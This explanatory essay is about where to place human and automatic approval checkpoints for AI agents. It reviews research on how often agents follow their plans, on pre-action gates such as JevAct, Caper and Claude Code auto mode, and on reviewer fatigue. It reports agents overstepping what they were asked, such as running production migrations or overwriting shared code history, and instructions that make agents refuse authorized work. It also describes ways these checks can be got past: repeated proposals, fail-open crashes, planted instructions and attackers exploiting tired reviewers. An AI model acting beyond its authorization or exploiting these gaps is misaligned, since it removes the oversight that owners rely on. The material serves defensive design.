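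This checkpoint falls within a stage, so it is justified only if it saves more work than the review takes. A first plan may be wrong much more often than a finished migration, and any work built on a wrong plan is wasted. If one plan in five takes a wrong approach, the reviewer notices half of these, and each wrong approach wastes $200 of work, then reviewing a plan saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $200 = $20.

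*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this selectively. If a plan exceeds a risk threshold set for the person who requested the work, the software sends a summary to a human approver and suspends the agent until the approver answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 approval systems it examined request approval for single commands or calls rather than whole plans. One exception is the coding agent Devin, which lets users attach comments or changes to a plan.

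Approving an agent's plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop running the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order. Agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs on simulated household tasks, one set of web tasks and a set of software repairs, depending on the model and the task. On another set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

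These figures are rough. The program's results agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators, who agreed just as weakly with each other. An agent may also depart from a plan because it has found something the plan didn't cover. The measure allows extra actions between the planned steps, which matters for approvals. An agent that carried out every step in order but also emailed the customers halfway through would have counted as following its plan.

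A harness can enforce the plan's order by giving the agent one step at a time. Oota and colleagues built several such versions, and some of them completed many more tasks. One version rewrites the remaining steps as new information comes in, so a person who approved the original plan may not have approved the one the agent finishes. Even an agent that follows the plan exactly can lose data, because "Move every address into the new table" describes both the right migration and the one that loses the flat numbers. The agent still has to stop before the migration so that the reviewer can check the script and its effect on the test data.

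### Before, during, after and by sampling

The research firm Gartner distinguishes four places for a human check, which ITmedia (2026) summarized in Japanese. In the address job, they would work as follows.

The migration warrants a check before the action because a wrong action would do more harm than the delay. Gartner reserves these checks for such cases because they add delay and labor every time.

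During the task, the agent pauses to ask when it becomes unsure. Suppose it finds 300 addresses with three lines, a format the plan didn't cover. Asking then takes less work than repairing 300 addresses later. Nobody could have marked this pause on the map, because the problem only appeared in the data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends checkpoints when uncertainty is high, as well as before consequential changes that are hard to reverse.

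Gartner's "after" check comes once the agent has produced its output but before anyone receives it. The agent might write the customer email and leave it in a queue until a reviewer reads it. The agent can keep working while the email waits, but this only works if the queue reliably holds the message. On the map, this is still a checkpoint before the email is sent.

Sampling means that a person regularly checks a fraction of the finished cases. It finds mistakes only after they have been made, so it is a poor safeguard for a one-off migration. For an agent that handles hundreds of address changes a day, sampling shows whether quality is slipping and provides the error rate used in the placement rule.

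Gartner also lists events that should trigger a check: low confidence, a sensitive topic such as a legal matter, an attempt to act outside the agent's permissions, a large sum or volume of data, and a fixed sampling quota. An agent with high confidence should still stop for a legal matter. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, wants organizations to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the approvers are still effective.

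### What each checkpoint should require

A checkpoint is only useful if it demands evidence about the action that comes next. For the address job, the requirements might be:

| Checkpoint | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| On the plan | The approach, the acceptance criteria, the unusual cases and the boundaries that the job will cross |
| Before the merge | The exact code change, test results for that version, and a list of what the merge sets off automatically |
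| Before the migration | Results from a recent copy of the database, including addresses with a second line, and a backup that someone has successfully restored |
| Before the email | The final text, the number and source of the recipients, and confirmation that the migration worked |

The evidence must also match the action that runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log entry recording Alice's approval doesn't identify which version she saw. In their design, a separate program holds the only credential for the irreversible action and checks four conditions before using it. The job must have passed through the approval required on the path it took. The decision must rest on the policy version and set of earlier records that the software fixed when the transaction began. The item about to run must have the same digital fingerprint as the approved one, so changing a single character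 invalidates the approval. If the software reuses an earlier decision or applies an automatic rule, it must show that the decision or rule fits the present case.

Without the separate credential, the agent could bypass the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that common coding tools typically leave the user's credentials accessible to the agent. Their evidence for the design is limited. Their checker accepted correct artificial workflows and rejected ones with planted faults, and they reconstructed 271,035 past records of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

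Roitman's sample code labels a tool that runs Python code as requiring human approval, but the label alone doesn't stop the tool from running. The harness requests approval only if the programmer has also supplied a function for doing so. The book's own example doesn't supply one, so the tool would run without a pause. A safer harness would refuse to run a labeled tool when that function is missing.

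A human reviewer can be just as ineffective. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. It helps to check for all four problems before counting a reviewer as a safeguard. An action can also pass its own checks and still complete something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to send an auditor a file when the user allowed only summary totals.

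### Releasing to a few users first

The agent could migrate a few customers first, wait, and continue only if nothing has gone wrong. Engineers call this a canary release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a gradual increase in exposure, with automatic criteria for continuing and triggers for rolling back. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports its use for new versions of a support agent. Each version starts at 1% to 5% exposure while the team watches error rates, customer satisfaction and how often the agent hands over to a person.

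Suppose the company has 10,000 customers and the $10,000 loss would fall evenly on them, at $1 each. Migrating 100 customers first puts only $100 at risk, so under the placement rule a pause before this batch is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1, and an automatic check may be enough. If this trial would reveal nine out of ten possible faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.2%. A pause before migrating the remaining 9,900 customers is then worth about $10, compared with $100 for the original migration. That still justifies a pause, but the review now prevents much less expected loss.

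The trial may reveal far fewer faults than that. If a fault affects one customer in 200, a random group of 100 has only about a 39% chance of including anyone affected, so the agent should deliberately choose customers with unusual addresses. The trial also has to last at least until the first parcels arrive, so that problems have time to appear.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before the release starts. Riskier changes may need stricter criteria, and the level of risk should also determine how many users the trial includes, how long it lasts, who approves it and who can reverse it. The paper warns against repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval as results come in. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for success, so the team needs either a statistical method designed for repeated checks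 or a fixed limit, such as stopping after the third wrong address.

A team can put other small steps before the canary. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a sequence of replaying past cases, testing in an isolated environment, a canary release, independent review and wider release. Roitman also describes a "shadow" mode, in which the new version runs alongside the old one but users receive only the old one's output. For the addresses, the agent could fill the new table while the website continues to read the old column, and compare the two. That would expose the missing flat numbers before any parcels went astray. If the agent then keeps the old column for a few weeks after the switch, it can still recover any line that the comparison missed. Deleting the column is now the irreversible step, and it can wait until the new table has been shown to work. The drawback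 is that the company has to maintain both versions for a while.

Sending the email in batches helps less. Starting with 100 customers may spare the other 9,900 a mistake, but the first 100 will already have read it, so an agent still has to pause before that batch if the message might contain someone else's address. A public announcement can't be released in batches, because its first reader can pass it on to everyone.

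## Automatic checks that stop an action before it runs

The map of the address job lists the actions that someone expected. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may take one that isn't on the map, or take an expected one that has an unexpected effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project, the command removes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it also removes the source code and its entire history. A map that lists the command as harmless is therefore wrong for the second project.

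The harness therefore has to check each action when the agent proposes it, using the actual request and the current state of the system.

### Why instructions are not enough

The easiest safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to ask before it deletes data or spends money. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) considers this adequate for many routine, low-stakes tasks, but not sufficient on its own where mistakes are serious. The model reads its instructions as text alongside everything else, so text in a web page or a tool's output can lead it to ignore them. Code placed between the model's request and the tool call runs every time, whatever the model has read.

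Instructions can also make an agent too cautious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models simulated requests about staff bonuses and company servers. Of these requests, 120 were unsafe to carry out because a detail, an approval or a way to confirm the result was missing. In the other 24, the user had explicitly authorized the action. With mild instructions to avoid guessing and to make sure that the user wanted to proceed, GPT-4o stopped 83% of the unsafe requests, up from 53%, but carried out only one of the 24 authorized requests, down from 19. The same instructions improved both results for GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models. A company can't predict the effect of such instructions without testing them, and it should test them again whenever it changes models.

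Some written rules are hard to enforce with software. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write in instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in permission controls. A permission pattern can block a command or a file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires reading the file's contents. Based on an automatic classifier, the study estimated that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, though human labels suggest the real share is much lower. Many of the remaining rules need a check that can read and interpret content.

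### How JevAct checks a call

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines ordinary code with a model's judgment. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the company's policy. For each tool that changes something, the model writes a list of yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and a short program that checks the records for violations. It wrote 86 questions for six airline tools.

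Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a flight. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. JevAct first lets the agent propose a message, which here contains a call to the cancellation tool.

The second step, the trigger, decides whether the proposal needs a check. A call that changes something does. So does an attempt to give up, either by transferring the customer to a person or by telling them that nothing more can be done. Everything else goes ahead, including calls that only read data. (A harmless read can still supply the data for a later leak, which is what the session guard described earlier looks for.)

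In the third step, the program reads the booking record and earlier tool results. It may find that the customer booked 312 hours ago, in economy and without insurance, and that the airline has not cancelled the flight. The program can decide from these facts without using a model. Other conditions depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked what cancelling would cost, and whether the agent listed the details and the customer then said yes. A second model, the judge, gives a probability for each of these conditions. It can interpret a conversation but is poor at arithmetic and comparing dates, so JevAct leaves those to the program.

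The fourth step is to commit or revise. If the program finds no violation and the answers satisfy the rule, the call runs. Otherwise, JevAct discards the proposed call and sends the agent the reason. The agent can then correct the call, ask the customer for missing information or explain why it can't cancel the flight.

A model writes the program and may misread the records. One early version treated an error message as a customer's record. The developers ran the program on past calls and had the model correct the program's mistakes. On airline tasks held back for testing, this reduced the share of correct calls that were wrongly flagged from 11.3% to 1.4%.

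### What the 0.05 threshold does

JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. For example, if the question is whether the customer confirmed the cancellation and the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 0.04, JevAct counts the answer as "no" and stops the call. At 0.10, JevAct counts the answer as "yes" and the call can run, even though the judge assigned a 90% probability that the customer never confirmed.

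This setting avoids needless interruptions but lets many mistakes through. In a test on 260 past airline calls with known outcomes, the judge flagged two of the 159 correct calls and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. Adjusting the threshold could catch more of the incorrect calls, but not the 42 that violated none of the questions. The questions come from the airline's policy, and a call can follow that policy without doing what the customer asked.

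For an irreversible action, an operator could make pausing the default and let the call run only if the judge gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.95. All other calls would go to a person. This would cause more interruptions, and *Think Before You Act* warns that the judge's probabilities may not match how often it is right. The operator should therefore choose the threshold by testing it on past calls.

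### What JevAct improved

*Think Before You Act* tests the gate on tau-squared-bench, the customer-service simulation used to test the session guard. Each agent attempted every task three times with JevAct and three times without it. On 114 telecom tasks, JevAct raised the share that agents solved in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. The share rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

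These impressive gains provide little evidence about whether checks can stop dangerous actions. In the telecom tasks, agents mostly fail by giving up before they have tried every repair, and JevAct's check on giving up addresses that failure. The result also depends on which model plays the simulated customer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1, the model used in the main tests, the gain disappeared, with an estimated change of −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

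The 50 airline tasks are more relevant to stage boundaries, since they test whether bookings, changes and cancellations follow the policy. The share solved in all three attempts rose for four models and fell for two. GPT-4.1 improved from 36% to 46%, while gpt-oss-20b fell from 48% to 44%. Each task accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance.

A further test with GPT-4.1, using one attempt per airline task, separated the parts of the gate:

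| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Program only | 68.0% |
| Program and judge | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the program, which suggests that a team should write as many of its checks as possible in code. Sending every call back once did not help GPT-4.1, so the content of the checks mattered. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending every change back for another look helped as much as the full gate, so some models may benefit mainly from a second attempt.

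### When the revisions run out

JevAct gives the agent two chances to revise a tool call that changes something. If it flags the first two proposals, it tells the agent to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again. Nothing enforces this, and a third call runs without a check. Stopping after two checks keeps a mistaken check from blocking a job forever.

That is a reasonable compromise for a draft, which someone can correct later. At an irreversible step, the same compromise lets an agent get a bad action through by proposing it three times. In the address job, JevAct could correctly flag the faulty migration twice and then let it delete the flat numbers.

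Other parts of JevAct also let the action through when something goes wrong. If the checking program crashes, JevAct proceeds as if it had found no violation. The developers also removed questions that the judge flagged on more than 10% of past calls to a tool, reasoning that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions, and JevAct counts removed questions as passed.

If a program crashes, an answer is uncertain or a second refusal occurs at an irreversible boundary, the action should stay on hold and the workflow should ask a person. The team should also check whether each removed question was the only protection against something that nobody can undo.

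### Missing details and missing approval

Many mistakes come from gaps in the request. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a manager who tells an agent, "Give Sarah a $500 bonus." The company's payment tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason. Only the amount is clear, because the company has two employees called Sarah and the manager gave no reason.

A constraint checkpoint checks for these gaps before the payment runs. Here the employee number and the reason are missing, so it stops the call and reports both, and the agent can ask which Sarah the manager means and what the bonus is for. The check is a fixed rule, since the tool's specification lists the required information. But a guess can easily get past a rule that checks only for empty fields, for example if the agent assumes the manager means Sarah Smith and fills in her number.

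The next check is a commitment checkpoint, which blocks the payment unless a separate model finds the manager's explicit approval of that particular payment in the conversation. The checkpoint uses a model rather than a simpler search for the word "yes" because people also approve things in other words, such as "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". The model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so a plausible excuse there can't affect the result.

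With these checkpoints, each of the seven models stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of the unsafe requests and carried out 75% to 91.7% of the authorized ones. GPT-4o completed 22 of 24 authorized requests, up from one under written instructions alone.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The agents with checkpoints also received an instruction not to ask for confirmation again once the user had given it, which may explain some of GPT-4o's recovery. The count of stopped requests includes warnings from a third check, which looks for a new entry in the payment ledger after the payment, so it can detect a failed payment but can't prevent a wrong one. The scenarios were simulated, and the 24 authorized requests are too few for precise comparisons between models.

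### Sorting actions before a model sees them

An earlier design reduces the number of actions that need judgment. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files for its user. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a language model decides whether the click needs the user's approval.

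This is simple to run and easy to understand, but the labels are coarse. An upload to the user's own private folder requires approval, while approval for a purchase may depend entirely on the model recognizing what a button does. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try the prototype. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. These preferences roughly follow the consequences, since anyone can remove an item from a cart.

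### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode that lets a model approve most risky actions without asking the user. Anthropic built it after incidents in which its coding agent did more than the user wanted, such as trying to run migrations on a production database.

The harness automatically allows some actions, including reading and searching files, editing files inside the project, and actions the user has specifically allowed in advance. Most other actions go to a classifier, including typed commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

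The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons through the decision before answering. Anthropic measured the effect of each stage:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

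The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some actions the first stage rightly blocked. For everyday coding, this tradeoff makes sense, because a tool that blocked one call in twelve would be exhausting to use. At a production boundary, a company might prefer to send everything the first stage blocks straight to a person. The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions at Anthropic, but a sample this small gives only a rough miss rate.

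In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorized by it.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions, but this leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

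*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed about four in five unauthorized actions. The miss rate was far higher than in Anthropic's sample because the requests left the permitted scope unclear and many of the actions were project file edits that never reach the classifier.

A company that uses auto mode should therefore add its own rule for edits to deployment configuration and other files that can change what a merge triggers.

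When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. This is safer than letting the next attempt run unchecked, but each new attempt is still another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

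1 − 0.83³ = 43%.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent. But it suggests that a single blocked action at an irreversible step should be enough to involve a person.

Auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), but the March post advises against using it instead of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

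### Running the command before deciding

A classifier that reads only the command can't tell whether the Makefile it runs will delete the source code. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which saves the state of a sandbox with no network access, runs the command there, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. The sandbox keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

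In one test, a user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command because data had been lost and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a task that used the same command and a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked the necessary command in only 1% of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same approving model blocked it in 61.8%, because it could not tell the two versions apart. The difference in harm was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks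 from another benchmark, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't test a customer email by sending it or a migration by running it on a production database on another server. For the address job, the agent has to run the migration on a copy and then again in production, where the data may have changed. A tool can also behave differently the second time, and an attacker could write a tool that does no harm until it runs outside the sandbox. None of the tests included such an attacker.

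The report also has to contain the right evidence. A smaller database was a useful warning in the test, but the address migration deletes an old column, so it could well shrink the database even if it worked correctly. A program that compares every old address with its new version would find the missing flat numbers.

### Choosing between rules, models and people

A fixed rule is best when the records contain the answer, because it gives the same result every time. A model is more useful when the answer depends on meaning, such as whether a code change does something the user didn't ask for. The model can approve an action on its own if a mistake would be easy to repair. If the action can't be undone, the model should be able to stop it, but approval should require a person.

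For the address job, the work could be divided like this:

| Boundary | Fixed rules | A model | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | The tests passed on this exact version, and the agent changed no deployment files | Looks for changes that the request doesn't explain | Decides if a check fails or the merge would also release the code |
| Migration | The command names the right database, someone has restored the backup successfully, and no address line disappeared on the copy | Compares the script with the approved plan | Always approves |
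| Email | The recipient list matches the affected customers, and each message goes to one customer | Looks for confusing text and other people's details | Always approves |

Automatic checks can also reduce how often a person has to look at less serious actions. In the earlier example, an action had a 2% chance of being wrong, a reviewer caught half of all mistakes, and a $5 pause was worthwhile if the possible loss exceeded $500. Suppose a classifier checks the action first and catches 83% of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's sample. Only 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.34% of actions would then be both wrong and missed, and the pause would be worthwhile only above

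$5 ÷ (0.0034 × 0.5) ≈ $2,900.

An action that could lose $1,000 no longer needs a reviewer, but the $10,000 migration still does. The calculation assumes the reviewer catches half of the mistakes the classifier misses. If the same vague request misleads both, the reviewer will catch fewer, and the company would do better to have the agent ask what the user meant.

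## How often to stop

Every check takes someone's time, even when the work is fine. Without checks, an agent may spend an hour building on a mistake from its first five minutes and then have to redo most of that work. As long as the agent can redo everything, the best number of pauses is the one that makes the whole job quickest.

### Redone work and interruptions

Suppose a job has 12 steps of five minutes each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. A check takes two minutes and catches every mistake. If it finds one, the agent repeats every step since the previous check, with the same chance of error.

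If there are *k* steps between checks, one attempt at a segment takes 5k + 2 minutes and has a 0.95ᵏ chance of being right, so the agent needs 1 ÷ 0.95ᵏ attempts on average. There are 12 ÷ k segments, which makes the average time for the whole job

(12 ÷ k) × (5k + 2) ÷ 0.95ᵏ minutes.

With one check at the end, the agent gets all 12 steps right 54% of the time, and the job takes 62 ÷ 0.540 = 115 minutes. With a check every four steps, it takes 3 × 22 ÷ 0.815 = 81 minutes. With a check after every step, it takes 12 × 7 ÷ 0.95 = 88 minutes.

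| Steps between checks | Minutes if nothing goes wrong | Average minutes | Reviewer's part of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 62 | 115 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 87 | 5 |
| 4 | 66 | 81 | 7 |
| 3 | 68 | 79 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 80 | 13 |
| 1 | 84 | 88 | 25 |

Checking every three steps is quickest, but any spacing from two to four steps comes within two minutes of it. The error rate matters more than small changes in spacing. If each step had only a 1% chance of going wrong, the workflow would take 70 minutes on average with a single final check, 68 with a check every six steps, and 85 with a check after every step.

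The averages weight the reviewer's minutes and the agent's minutes equally, which few companies would do. If a minute of the reviewer's time counts five times as much as a minute of the agent's, checking every six steps becomes the best choice in the original example.

### A check that the spacing can't replace

Suppose the fifth step sends an email to customers. The quickest schedule has checks after steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the email goes out before anyone checks step 4. With only a final check, there is a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance that at least one of the first four steps is wrong when customers receive the email. The formula doesn't account for this harm because it assumes that repeating a segment repairs any mistake in it.

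Checking every four steps would put a check right before the email, but only by luck. If the preparation took one more step, the email would be the sixth step and the check would come one step too early. The engineer should therefore place a check immediately before the irreversible step and then space the others around it. The reviewer also has to read the email itself, since the fifth step has its own 5% chance of going wrong.

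In this example, adding an extra check after step 4 to the three-step schedule raises the average time only from 79.3 to 80.1 minutes, because the check also shortens the segment that the agent might have to repeat. Any later repeat must leave out the email. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks elsewhere, but whether the email needs one depends on the possible loss, as in the placement rule.

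### Choosing the spacing from how people find mistakes

Assuming that a mistake means repeating the whole segment can overstate the lost work, because a person who finds the mistake can often keep the steps before it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked seeing the work only at the end. One also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

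Most participants looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that point.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model for choosing when to ask. Each step has its own probability of success and its own times for confirming a result, inspecting the step and redoing it. For every possible next check, the model calculates the average time for the rest of the job, using the chance that everything is right and the chance that the first mistake is in each step. In the example above, with a check after four steps, the chance that the first mistake is in step 3 is 0.95² × 0.05 = 4.5%. In that case, the reviewer would inspect three steps, and the agent would redo two instead of four.

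An algorithm does this for the end of the job first and works backwards, so it has already found the fastest way to finish from each later step. It always places a check at the end, and it places the others more densely where the agent is least reliable. In a simulated job of 16 steps, the researchers gave four steps in the middle a 75% chance of success and the others 90% or 95%, and the model placed its checks more densely in the middle. When all 16 steps were equally reliable, the model placed a check at nearly every step if the success rate was 70% or lower, but only at the end if it was 99%.

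They then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent on an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step cooking game. Participants did each task twice with different content, once with the model's checks and once with only a final check. The researchers planted a mistake in the same place in both versions.

The model's checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower, since there was little left to redo. People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had fewer steps to consider at once. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single final check and two had no preference.

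The saving in ordinary use could be smaller. Every timed comparison involved a run with a planted mistake, but at the success rates the researchers assumed for their agents, about one run in three would have had no mistakes, and extra checks in those runs only take time. The study also compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps. The assumed success rates, 87.5% to 93% per step, came from trial runs with the agents available to the researchers. A company today might well use more reliable agents, which would need fewer checks.

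The model includes only time, but Zhou, Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake may also cost money or delete something permanently. They suggest that future work study mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### When people stop looking

These calculations also assume that reviewers check the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. As requests accumulate, approval fatigue can lead people to approve without reading, or to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports about agents working with files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some users choose to approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

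An approval can therefore be a poor sign that someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A harness that stops asking about an action because the user has approved it twenty times may be relying on approvals the user gave only because they were tired.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of fatigue in code review. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects. From the tenth of reviews where the reviewer had the least experience to the tenth where the reviewer had the most, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell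 from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5 points come from pooling everyone's reviews, which gives more weight to people with many reviews. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and averaged across people, approval rose by about six points, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

Neither smaller changes nor a general increase in reviewer leniency explains the trend. The changes did not get smaller over the period, and approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

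But this was an observational study with no measure of code quality, and the agents' code may have improved, since the companies behind the four main agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues argue that habit explains the results better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Better code could produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on and more reason to approve. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

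The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a change spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading and can't separate fatigue from better code. To do that, researchers would have to plant the same defects early in some people's reviews and late in others'.

### A model of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what fatigue would mean for the number of requests. In his model, the chance that a reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

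r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, *C* is their capacity, *s* is how much reliability they lose with each request beyond it, and *r_min* is the lowest reliability they can reach. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r_min* to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable until they have handled 25 requests. After 40, their reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 70%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

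In the address job, a harness that asks for approval only at stage boundaries might present the migration as the second request of the day, when this imaginary reviewer would certainly notice the missing flat numbers. If the harness also asks about every file edit, the migration might come after 60 other requests. By then the harmless ones would have used up so much of the reviewer's attention that they would have only a 30% chance of noticing.

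Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many difficult ones. A language model scored each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer received every action above a chosen score. These are the results for a capacity of 25:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 64%, the best setting | 42% |
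| 100% | 57% |

Asking about every action was therefore less safe than asking about some, although even the best setting let through far too many harmful actions. In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. If a harness asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. If it asks for approval of 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss the malicious one.

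Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. If reliability is assumed to fall steeply enough with each request, some number of requests will always be too many, so the calculation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. Turan acknowledges this and names a study of real reviewers as the next step. The model also has no breaks, so a reviewer who stops for the day after 65 requests is just as tired the next morning. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests ways to tie an approval to a specific effect, also uses simulated approvers, including a "fatigued" one that approves more often as prompts accumulate.

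The paper's figure for disagreement about risk needs the same caution, because the three reviewers were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Their labels for the 125 actions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, which shows how much the instructions changed the model's answers. Real engineers might agree more or less than these personas did.

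### What Anthropic measured

According to Anthropic's August 2026 post about making auto mode the default in Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An Anthropic post in March gave the approval rate for permission prompts as 93%.

The high approval rate doesn't show how carefully people look. Most prompts concern routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those. Rejected plans are also weak evidence of better attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. A user might reject one because they prefer another design, without having noticed any danger.

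An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and once per session the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through the other 11%.

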